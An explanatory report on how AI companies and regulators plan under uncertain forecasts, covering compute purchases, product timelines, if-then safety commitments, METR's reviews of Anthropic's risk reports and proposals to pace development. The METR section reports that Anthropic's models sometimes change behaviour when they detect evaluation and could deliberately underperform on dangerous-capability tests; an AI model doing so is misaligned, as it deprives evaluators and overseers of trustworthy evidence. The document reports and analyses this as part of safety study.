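Companies keep their commitments short where they can, and otherwise pay extra for flexibility or hold spare cash. How much forecasting they need depends on lead time, the delay between committing to something and having it. A team that can change its software in a week hardly needs a forecast, but a company that orders a data centre needs one that extends well past opening day, because the payments continue for years.

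Suppose a company can't tell whether demand will grow fivefold or tenfold a year. After t years, the high forecast is 2ᵗ times the low one, so it is only 19% higher after three months, but twice as high after one year and four times as high after two.

Anthropic makes decisions at both ends of this range. The examples below come from interviews with its staff and from the IPO prospectus it filed in 2026, as described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

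| Decision | Lead time | How long it binds the company |
|---|---|---|
| Change a feature of Claude Code | About a week | Not at all |
| Rent chips that SpaceX already runs | Weeks | Until early 2027, then 90 days' notice |
| Reserve capacity from a cloud company | 12 to 18 months | Seven to ten years |
| Have a data centre built | One to two years | Often five years or more, with some payments as late as 2045 |

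### Products that a team can change in a week

In 2025 OpenAI planned its products a quarter at a time, within a loose longer-term direction. Kevin Weil, then its chief product officer, expected teams to drop parts of each plan as they learned more, according to *OpenAI’s CPO on how AI changes must-have skills, moats, coding, startup playbooks* (Lenny's Newsletter). He thought the plans were useless but the planning was helpful, because it made people stop and ask what had worked. OpenAI has since released a main model about every eight weeks, so a quarterly plan rarely spans more than two new models.

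In Lenny Distilled's *OpenAI's CPO on how AI changes must-have skills, moats, coding, startup playbooks* (2025), Weil also explains that longer plans are difficult because a model that is right 60% of the time needs a very different product from one that is right 95% or 99.5% of the time. Outsiders' benchmark forecasts typically miss by about eight points, which can be the difference between a product that runs by itself and one that needs a person to check every answer.

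A competitor's release can also force a company to change its plans. After Google released a new Gemini model to rave reviews in November 2025, Sam Altman responded with a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, which delayed other projects (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI goes from stock market savior to burden as AI risks mount*, 2025). Short plans made it easier to change course, but the delayed teams still lost time.

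Anthropic's Claude Code team relies on experiments more than on plans. Its head of product, Cat Wu, told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that two years earlier a product manager would typically have spent six months consulting customers and colleagues and writing a detailed specification before anyone wrote code. Now, she said, an idea may become a working feature in only a week. The team gives each feature to Anthropic's own staff and releases it only if enough of them keep using it.

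This means measuring demand instead of forecasting it. Wu would have misjudged demand for at least one feature. She didn't see why anyone would want to control a session on their laptop from a phone, but the feature became popular.

The method works less well when staff and customers want different things. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, gave an example in an interview transcribed on the website Versolexis. The team replaced the list of files that Claude was reading with a short summary. Anthropic's staff used that version for a month, but customers disliked it after the release. They also disliked the first setting the team added to restore the details, so the team kept revising it. The mistake did little harm because the team could correct it quickly. Wu makes an exception for infrastructure, where engineers still have to get all the details right.

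### Building for a model that does not exist yet

Cherny's rule is to build for the model that will exist six months from now. A team picks something that current models do badly but are getting better at, releases a simple product, and waits for the models to improve. He says Claude Code wrote perhaps 10% of his code when it came out in February 2025. The team kept it as a plain text window partly because they thought no interface they designed would still be relevant in six months.

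The rule also discourages teams from building much software to compensate for a model's weaknesses. Cherny estimates that such "scaffolding" can improve performance by 10% to 20%, but that the next model usually eliminates the gain. If models arrive eight weeks apart and the scaffolding takes three weeks to build, customers benefit for only five weeks.

Wu has used a shorter horizon. In 2025, she said in Latent Space's *Claude Code* that the team's long-term roadmap began with what models would do well in three months, though she called that number arbitrary. She expected models to complete more complex tasks with less supervision. Forecasts of broad trends like this have the best record, and this one doesn't depend on any particular model arriving on time.

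Models sometimes gain an ability later than a team hopes. *Cat Wu on AI Product*, a set of notes on a 2026 interview, describes several attempts to build an automatic code reviewer. None was reliable enough to release until the generation of models that included Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Wu recommends building such prototypes early and testing each new model in them, and Lenny's Newsletter's *How Anthropic's product team moves faster than anyone else* lists this advice among her main points. At Anthropic, a failed attempt takes up a few people's time; Claude Code itself began with a team of three.

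The same delay could ruin a start-up that has one product and enough money for a year. If the model ability it needs takes fifteen months to arrive instead of six, the start-up can go bankrupt even if it was right about the direction of progress. A company that has already sold the feature may have to hire people to do the work that the model can't. Wu warns against designing for an imagined, extremely capable model. She thinks getting the most out of the current one is the harder skill.

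When models gain an ability earlier than expected, old workarounds hinder them. When code needed the same edit in 20 places, early models often stopped after 5, so the Claude Code team added a to-do list that made them finish. Later models finish without it. For the newest models, the team also cut Claude Code's standing instructions by 80%, after finding that examples and prohibitions written for weaker models were limiting stronger ones.

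Nearly all this evidence is testimony from people whose products succeeded. Cherny admits that about half his ideas are bad and that it wasn't obvious Claude Code would succeed. Companies that built products for a model ability that never arrived seldom give interviews about it, so nobody knows how often the six-month rule works.

Building for the model six months away is a riskier bet for outsiders than for Anthropic's staff. Wu's team often meets the researchers to discuss what the next models should be able to do, and staff can usually try a model weeks before the public.

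### How much computing power to buy

Buyers of computing power can't wait and see as software teams can, because it takes a year or two to build or reserve a data centre. When Dario Amodei explained to Patel in February 2026 how he decides how much to buy for Anthropic, he was choosing the capacity for late 2027. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion and had been growing roughly tenfold a year. Two more years at that rate would bring it to $1 trillion.

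Amodei said that if Anthropic bought enough computing power for $1 trillion of revenue and earned $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. With fivefold growth, its revenue would be only $250 billion. He therefore bought less computing power than tenfold growth would require, and accepted the risk of having more customers than Anthropic could serve.

Amodei also gave a simplified example of what happens when a company guesses wrong. It spends $100 billion a year on computing power, and every dollar's worth that it uses to serve customers brings in $3. Whatever the customers don't need goes to research. With demand of D billion dollars,

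profit = D − 100, and computing power left for research = 100 − D/3

| Demand | Used to serve customers | Left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $20 billion | $80 billion | −$40 billion |
| $150 billion (as planned) | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $240 billion | $80 billion | $20 billion | $140 billion |

A company in the first row may run out of money. A company in the last row makes a large profit but has little computing power left to train its next model, and customers may leave when a rival releases a better one. In this example, a very high profit is a sign that the company underestimated demand.

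If a company underestimates demand, it can cover some of the shortfall with computing power meant for research. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic used at most 27% of its computing power to serve customers in the first half of 2026. Anthropic treats all its capacity as one shared pool, so it could in principle move chips quickly from research to customers. That would protect its current revenue but hurt its later models.

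Supply can also arrive at the wrong time. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) points out that Anthropic can't serve its customers if chips arrive late, and pays for idle machines if they arrive before there is enough demand.

### Anthropic's revenue in 2026

Anthropic underestimated its own growth. TeamDay's *Dario Amodei on AI's 'Cone of Uncertainty' Problem* reports that in December 2025, Amodei thought the next year's revenue could be anywhere from $20 billion to $50 billion. He said that extending the past pattern would give $100 billion, but he didn't believe it.

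Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $30 billion by April, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to a company statement in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*. A month later, Amodei told developers that the company had expected to grow tenfold in 2026 but was on pace to grow eightyfold. He hoped for "some more normal numbers", according to Daily Tribune's *Anthropic chases more computing muscle* (2026).

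*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, to $17 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi attributes the slowdown mainly to people disliking several of Anthropic's models and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra. If that is right, Anthropic's sales depend on a technical lead that often lasts only weeks, while its payments for computing power run for years.

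EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts the company's annualized revenue at about $81 billion on 31 October, nine times the figure ten months earlier. Even if Amodei's December range referred to actual revenue for the calendar year, Anthropic will probably exceed it. The company took in about $33 billion in the first nine months, and a fourth quarter at October's pace would bring the total to about $53 billion. The simple extrapolation that Amodei rejected has been closer than his own range. However, it would not have helped predict when the growth would occur, since revenue can grow tenfold in a year with 144% growth in one quarter and 47% in another.

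Buying too little computing power caused visible problems. In the spring, several AI companies, including Anthropic, ran short, which led to outages, rationing and higher prices, according to Mint's *OpenAI Misses Key Revenue, User Targets in High-Stakes Sprint Toward IPO*. Anthropic then rented extra capacity on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second.

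Anthropic mainly blamed the short-term contracts, but it also recorded a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, without which it would have made a profit. The adjusted operating margin, which excludes such charges, is a better guide to what the contracts cost. It fell from 19% to 15%. Even if the contracts caused the whole drop, guessing too low cost Anthropic about $0.7 billion, which is tolerable in a quarter when revenue rose by $5.4 billion.

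Since then, Anthropic has committed to much larger purchases. EconoTimes puts its total commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing power and related infrastructure, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. That portion averages about $108 billion a year over roughly four years, a third more than October's annualized revenue. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover about 16 months at that average. Anthropic can pay these bills without another year of tenfold growth, but only if it keeps growing.

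### OpenAI's revenue in 2026

OpenAI took the opposite approach. Mint describes a "buy everything" strategy under which Altman signed deals for about $600 billion of future spending in 2025, arguing that a shortage of computing power was the main limit on OpenAI's growth. ChatGPT then missed an internal goal of one billion weekly users by the end of the year, as well as its 2025 revenue target. After OpenAI missed several monthly revenue targets in early 2026, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told colleagues she worried the company might not be able to pay for future contracts. Altman and Friar said publicly that they agreed on buying as much computing power as possible.

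In February OpenAI told investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing power by 2030, but the figure in a July presentation was $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The July figure includes infrastructure, so part of the difference may come from a broader definition.

OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026 also rose, from a target of $30 billion, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in*, to about $36 billion in the July presentation. But growth stalled in the autumn. Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* reports that OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of $50 billion, about 20% below its internal target for the quarter, and attributes much of the shortfall to a slow start for GPT-6.2. Shares in SoftBank, a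 major investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 10% in a day.

OpenAI may therefore beat its original target for the year and still miss its target for the last quarter. Missing an internal target is only weak evidence of poor forecasting, since managers often set targets high to motivate people. A 20% miss is also small compared with the errors in outsiders' forecasts of AI revenue, but it matters more to a company that has already committed to spending the expected revenue.

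### Paying for the right to decide later

A company can reduce both risks by committing to a moderate amount and paying extra for the right to expand. Suppose a company uses 10 blocks of computing capacity today and will need 15 next year if demand grows by half, or 30 if demand triples. A block on a long-term contract costs $1 billion a year whether or not customers use it, and brings in $2 billion if they do. The company can also buy an option on 15 extra blocks, which costs $0.2 billion a block now and another $1.3 billion for each block it later decides to use.

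| Plan | Profit if demand grows by half | Profit if demand triples | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to 30 blocks | $0 | $30 billion | $15 billion |
| Commit to 15 blocks | $15 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Commit to 15, with an option on 15 more | $12 billion | $22.5 billion | $17.25 billion |

An optional block that the company uses costs $1.5 billion in total, 50% more than a committed one. The option still gives the highest average profit. It is never the best plan in hindsight, because a company that knew the growth rate in advance would commit to exactly the right amount.

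The option is worth buying if the chance of tripling is between about 29% and 62%. Below that range the company should commit to only 15 blocks, and above it to all 30. A better forecast can therefore make the option unnecessary. At even odds, the option also stops being worthwhile if each extra block costs more than $1.6 billion to use.

Average profit also understates the option's value to a company that might go bankrupt. The first plan earns no profit in the bad case, so any other expense would cause a loss.

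Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX works partly like an option. Under the terms Willison quotes from SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month from May 2026 until May 2029, and either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice. By October they had expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything. The larger total is about 15% of the roughly $800 billion in deals that Tom's Hardware counted.

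Most of the rest is much harder to get out of. An earlier version of the prospectus covered $518 billion of spending, about 80% of which Anthropic could not cancel or would have to pay regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. If Anthropic uses less than it promised to buy from Google, it has to pay Google the difference.

The SpaceX deal protects Anthropic well against weak demand but poorly against strong demand, because either company can end it. SpaceX trains its own Grok models in the same data centres, so it would have the most reason to take the chips back when computing power is scarce, which is also when Anthropic would need them most.

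### Shocks from governments and suppliers

Some events leave companies no time to plan. A US export-control order issued on 12 June 2026 interrupted the launch of Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's two most advanced models were unavailable until 1 July. Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled that quarter, and its published figures don't show how much the withdrawal cost. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

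Another US rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been using such data centres abroad to access Nvidia chips without importing them. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that one developer, Moonshot, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access completely. A company may need a year or two to replace the computing power it loses to a rule that a government can impose in days.

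Shortages develop more slowly, so companies can see them coming but often can't avoid them. In November the International Energy Agency named delayed grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment as limits on data centre growth. Anthropic warns investors about similar risks, including permits and lawsuits that delay power connections, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. IBTimes UK reports that in June a US regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres. The reforms may eventually help, but they make new connection dates harder to predict.

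Companies can use contracts to determine who pays for a delay. Nscale, one of Anthropic's smaller suppliers, can bill only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. In Anthropic's $41.3 billion deal with another supplier, Lambda, either company can cancel most of the deal if Lambda doesn't secure its building in time. These terms save Anthropic money if the suppliers fail, but it would still lack the chips.

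For that reason Anthropic also spreads its work over four kinds of chip, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and uses software to assign jobs among them. A shortage of one kind is then less likely to stop all work. This takes extra engineering, since programs written for one kind of chip usually need changes before they run well on another.

### What customers can do

Customers can't know which model will be best in a year, but they can make it easy to switch. Observer argues that several models can do most business tasks equally well, so customers will choose the cheapest, though this is a commentator's judgment rather than a measurement. There were signs of customers choosing on price by June 2026, when Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that some companies were reconsidering their AI spending and looking at cheaper models.

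A customer needs its own tests to switch models safely. For example, the Claude Code team, which uses Anthropic's models much as a customer does, has a private set of tests for its code reviewer. It runs the full set on each new model and switches if the new model does better than the old one. When a faulty change gets past the reviewer and causes an incident, the team adds that change to the tests. Public benchmarks can't replace these tests because they saturate and don't include the customer's own past mistakes.

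Tests take work to write, and they never cover everything. Wu told Willison that users hated it when Claude Code suggested it was time to go to sleep, and that her team was writing tests for such behaviour in response to complaints. Preparing to switch models also takes work. Claude Code needs different standing instructions for different models, so a customer that wants a second model ready has to maintain two sets. The customer may also have to avoid useful features that only one model has.

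The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June shows why it is useful to keep a second model available. A company that had kept an older model working could have switched back quickly. One that had rebuilt a product around Fable 5 in the model's first three days would have had to wait 19 days or redo the work.

Short contracts let customers benefit from falling prices. Anthropic told investors that Fable 5.1 cut the cost of typical workloads by about 25% compared with Fable 5, which came out twelve weeks earlier. Suppose the price of the same work keeps falling by 25% every three months. Over a year, a customer paying the current price would spend 2.73 times the first quarter's bill (1 + 0.75 + 0.56 + 0.42), while one that fixed the first price would spend 4 times. A one-year fixed-price contract would need a discount of about 32% to match the cost of paying current prices. But prices don't always fall,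 and customers without reserved capacity had little protection against the rationing and price rises of spring 2026.

Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Updated S-1* (2026), a second-hand account of a draft prospectus, reports that many of Anthropic's large customers lack long-term contracts and that two customers account for 20% of its revenue. This flexibility protects the customers but adds to Anthropic's risk, because they can leave within weeks while Anthropic owes Amazon money until 2036.

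Customers can also spend in stages, giving a project more money or more freedom only after it has worked on a small scale. Anthropic did something similar when it began letting AI review its code without a person. At first, people checked every change, but the team stopped checking changes to particular files once the automatic reviewer was catching every problem there. The transition took more than six months, and people still review the most critical code.

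Staging is slow, and models change in the meantime. About three new releases can come out in six months, so the results of the first stage may describe a model that nobody uses any more. Companies can keep the comparison up to date by rerunning the same tests on each release. Employees' impressions are a poor substitute for these tests, as METR's 2025 trial with programmers showed.

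## How can safety work and regulation be planned without a reliable forecast?

Safety teams and governments face the same lead-time problem as companies that buy computing power, but their mistakes can harm people who had no say in the decision. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, says that officials who act early may write bad rules and obstruct useful work, because nobody understands the risks well yet, while those who wait may have to tolerate a high level of risk.

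Some early preparation is useful no matter when advanced AI arrives. Sarma and colleagues give technical expertise, the ability to test models and international forums as examples. Early rules are riskier. Large companies can afford to comply more easily than start-ups can, badly drafted limits may block defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the inventions that rules discouraged people from attempting. People can also use the argument that a catastrophe would be terrible to justify almost any amount of spending.

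Waiting for proof works only when the response is quick. A government can wait to see job losses before it pays displaced workers, but it may need years to pass the laws and set up the offices needed to do so. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to change completely. He says that safety advocates, including Anthropic, therefore spent years supporting measures that kept options open, such as transparency laws, chip export controls and data collection on jobs.

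### Ord's case for planning across many dates

Toby Ord thinks planners should stop choosing between early and late dates. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he forecasts when AI will double the rate of scientific progress and be able to take over the world if its aims were wrong. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrower range.

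Ord warns policymakers against picking the date they like because experts are unsure. That would be like a mayor hearing that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carrying on as if it won't. Ord also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, which will probably happen only when the AI arrives. He divides Kokotajlo's older forecast into US presidential terms and gets 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. On these figures, a government that planned only for the most likely term would be wrong about two times in three.

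Ord recommends putting more effort into preparing for the early arrival of transformative AI than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. But he would also keep some projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect. Ord sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives before then, so the risk of being too late removes only about 20% of the book's expected value. If it arrives later, governments will have changed and perhaps the leading companies too, so he is wary of plans that depend on who is in charge today.

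The result depends heavily on that one-in-five chance. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of a similar milestone before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Someone who sees a 50% chance that a five-year project will come too late should choose it only if it would be more than twice as valuable as a quick one. Ord thinks a person's best option is often several times better than the second best, so some slow projects would still be worth choosing at those odds.

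Planning for many dates can spread effort too thinly. If useful testing takes eight engineers and an agency has ten, dividing them among three projects may produce no useful testing. A field with many funders and organizations can avoid this problem, because Ord's advice is mainly about the whole community's portfolio, within which each person or group can still specialize. A small agency can't diversify in the same way, so it needs one plan that works reasonably well for most of the possible dates.

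### Choosing a plan that is never terrible

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed in the early 2000s, is a method for choosing a plan without first agreeing on probabilities. Planners work out how each plan would perform in many possible futures, sometimes thousands of simulated ones, and choose one that does tolerably in most of them. They then look for the futures in which that plan fails and try to fix it.

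Suppose a government may need a laboratory to test dangerous models. The laboratory takes a year to build and costs $1 billion a year from the day work starts. Without it, dangerous models cause $10 billion of harm a year. Instead of building now, the government could hire a small team for $0.2 billion a year to watch for signs that the danger is a year away, and order the laboratory when the team sees them. Hiring the team takes six months. The table shows spending before the danger arrives plus any harm, in billions of dollars.

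| Plan | Fast progress (danger in 1 year) | Steady progress (danger in 4 years) | Slow progress (no danger within 10 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the laboratory now | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Wait until the danger arrives | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Hire a team to watch for signs | 5.6 | 1.6 | 2 |

A plan's regret is how much more it costs than the cheapest plan for the future that occurs. The largest regret is $10 billion for building now, $9 billion for waiting and $4.6 billion for the team. The team is the cheapest plan only under steady progress, but its largest regret is about half that of either alternative.

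The team's plan has two weaknesses. If progress is steady and the team misses the signs, the cost rises from $1.6 billion to $10.8 billion, so building now is better when the chance of missing them exceeds about 26%. The plan also has the team starting too late if progress is fast. Borrowing staff to start in two months would then cut the cost from $5.6 billion to about $2.5 billion.

The example also shows that the government can choose a plan without a precise forecast. If slow and steady progress are equally likely, the original team plan has a lower average cost than building now unless the chance of fast progress is above about 53%. Officials whose predicted dates differ by decades may still agree on whether the chance is that high.

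### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment settles in advance which signs the team should look for and what it should do when it sees them, by specifying a threshold, a test and a response. For example, the threshold might be a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The test would be a trial comparing novices with and without the model. If the model crossed the threshold, the company's promised response would be to withhold release until it had filters that block such help and security that prevents theft. People can support the same promise whether they expect such a model next year or in 2040.

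Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, compares these commitments to the first version of a software product, which a company releases to find its faults. He would prefer critics to ask how often companies revise their commitments, and whether they resolve the questions they leave open, instead of complaining that the first drafts lack rigour. This approach suits a field where the risks are poorly understood, but a company can also revise a promise because keeping it has become inconvenient.

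Sarma and colleagues doubt that governments should tie automatic responses to a threshold. AI has passed professional examinations and saturated difficult benchmarks, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They prefer triggers that prompt officials to reconsider their assumptions, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself. Even this trigger is open to dispute, because a model's time horizon depends so much on the kind of work.

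### How early the trigger must fire

A trigger set at the level of danger fires too late. Suppose AI becomes dangerous in some way when its time horizon reaches a working month, or 167 hours. The safeguards take six months to build, and the company tests its models every three months. In the worst case, AI passes the trigger the day after a test. The company finds out three months later and then needs another six months. The warning time W must therefore cover the preparation time P and the interval between tests I:

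W ≥ P + I

If the time horizon doubles every d months, the company should set the trigger no higher than

trigger = 167 hours / 2^(W/d)

| Interval between tests | Trigger if the time horizon doubles every 7 months | Trigger if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 68 hours | 30 hours |
| 1 month | 84 hours | 43 hours |

METR's estimate in November 2026 was about 40 hours. If the company tests quarterly and assumes the faster growth rate, it should already have started to prepare. If it had instead assumed the older seven-month doubling time and growth was faster, it could have as little as seven weeks to do six months of work.

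The trigger should be lower still to allow for measurement error. If a test might report only half of a model's true time horizon, the company should halve the trigger, from 30 hours to 15. A lower trigger causes more false alarms, and after several of them managers may ignore a real one. Building some safeguards in advance shortens P, so the company can use a higher trigger and have fewer false alarms.

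### What the companies have promised

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from early 2026, relies more on regular reports than on fixed promises. Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months, maintain a list of planned safety work, and require senior leaders and the board to approve large advances in capability. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, interprets the policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks all companies should have to do.

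thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a dispute over this change. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, accused Anthropic of abandoning its promise to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility. He pointed out that it had Mythos-class models in February but did not release one generally until June, when it had better protection against their use in cyberattacks. That delay was costly and is good evidence that Anthropic can restrain itself without a binding rule. It doesn't show what Anthropic would do when a delay costs much more.

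OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it rewrote in April 2025, has two main thresholds. A model with "high" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI roughly applied an if-then commitment when it restricted Astra in August, since it acted on early signs that the model had critical hacking abilities without waiting for proof.

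The framework gives two ways for AI self-improvement to count as critical. One is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. The other is an improvement as large as a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls the second a lagging indicator. It would give almost no warning, because rapid self-improvement would already have been under way for several months by the time engineers had the data to confirm it.

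Signatories to the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also have to make forecasts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. Signatories define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions.

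Companies seem to see a finished model only about six to fourteen weeks before outsiders do, so an honest estimate of when they will reach the next tier will often span a very wide range. It can still be useful because the early end of the range matters more than the median. If a company's median estimate is 14 months but it sees a 10% chance of reaching the tier within five, it should probably start now on safeguards that take six months. Companies may be tempted to give late dates because early ones invite scrutiny. The EU's AI Office could discourage this by scoring past estimates for accuracy and publishing the results.

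### METR's reviews of Anthropic

These plans work only if the tests can detect danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers February to July. According to rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, where models pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It kept its estimate of the risk from automated AI research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests had saturated. Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse.

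METR examined the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

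A safety conclusion that depends on a model's limited capability becomes less reliable with every release. If METR is right, a "low risk" finding in July is weak evidence about risk the following summer, even if Anthropic's safeguards stay just as good.

The review was fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text.

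Another difficulty is that models may recognize when they are being tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's models sometimes changed their behaviour when they noticed they were being evaluated. Anthropic thinks this may happen more often than its researchers can detect, and that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Passing such a test is therefore strong evidence that a model has the ability, but failing is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

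In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered the danger that AI would speed up AI research so much that safety work could not keep up. METR had much better access this time. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Zvi, thought that Anthropic had also passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against its policy.

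METR's review came just over sixteen weeks after 15 July, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime. A trigger that depends on outside confirmation has to allow for that delay too. Adding four months to the nine months in the earlier example would lower the trigger from 30 hours to about 14.

Outside review can improve a company's case, though slowly. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text. Anthropic has also changed its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons since the February report. Better knowledge may well justify such changes, but if the company keeps changing its thresholds, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a model has crossed one.

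### Slowing down so that evidence can catch up

If tests and safeguards take too long, the alternative is to slow development. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026 signed by more than 1,100 AI company employees, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has also called for caution.

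In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He thought even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. He proposed independent evaluators inside companies, coordination among democratic countries, and then an attempt to reach agreement with rivals such as China. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support.

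In late November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law, while still rejecting a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists its five principles:

- Companies would assess risks when they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
- A government agency or approved outsiders would test models, and officials could block dangerous ones.
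- Independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
- After a large advance, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation, and an agency could extend the wait.
- Officials could stop the training or use of a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities.

The waiting period would not stop research, because engineers could keep using the previous model. If the old model speeds up research by a factor of u and the new one by a factor of v, a wait of T days delays progress by

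T · (1 − u/v) days

If the old model speeds up work by a factor of 1.7 and the new one by a factor of 2, a 90-day wait delays the work by about two weeks. If the factors are 2 and 5, the delay is 54 days. The rule therefore slows work only slightly while each model helps a little more than the last, but much more if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. If each generation has to help build the next, a 90-day wait also limits development to at most about four generations a year.

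The wait also gives people time to study the new model. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a single evaluation, and its investigation of Anthropic's research took 77 days. A wait of 60 to 90 days is about right for an investigation like that. Anthropic is now trying a 14-day wait, which leaves time for perhaps one evaluation, with an exception for safety and security research.

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Mynavi News reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident caused the delay.

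### Objections to pacing

The main objection is that rivals won't wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A model has typically kept the top position for only about seven weeks, so Anthropic could lose its lead by delaying even six weeks. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

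A law that covered every American company would solve this problem within the US, but not between the US and China. Amodei thinks US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Unless Chinese developers waited too, four waits a year that each delayed US companies by two weeks would use up about two months of that lead. Four 54-day delays would use up about seven months, so the policy would reduce the lead most in the situation it is meant for.

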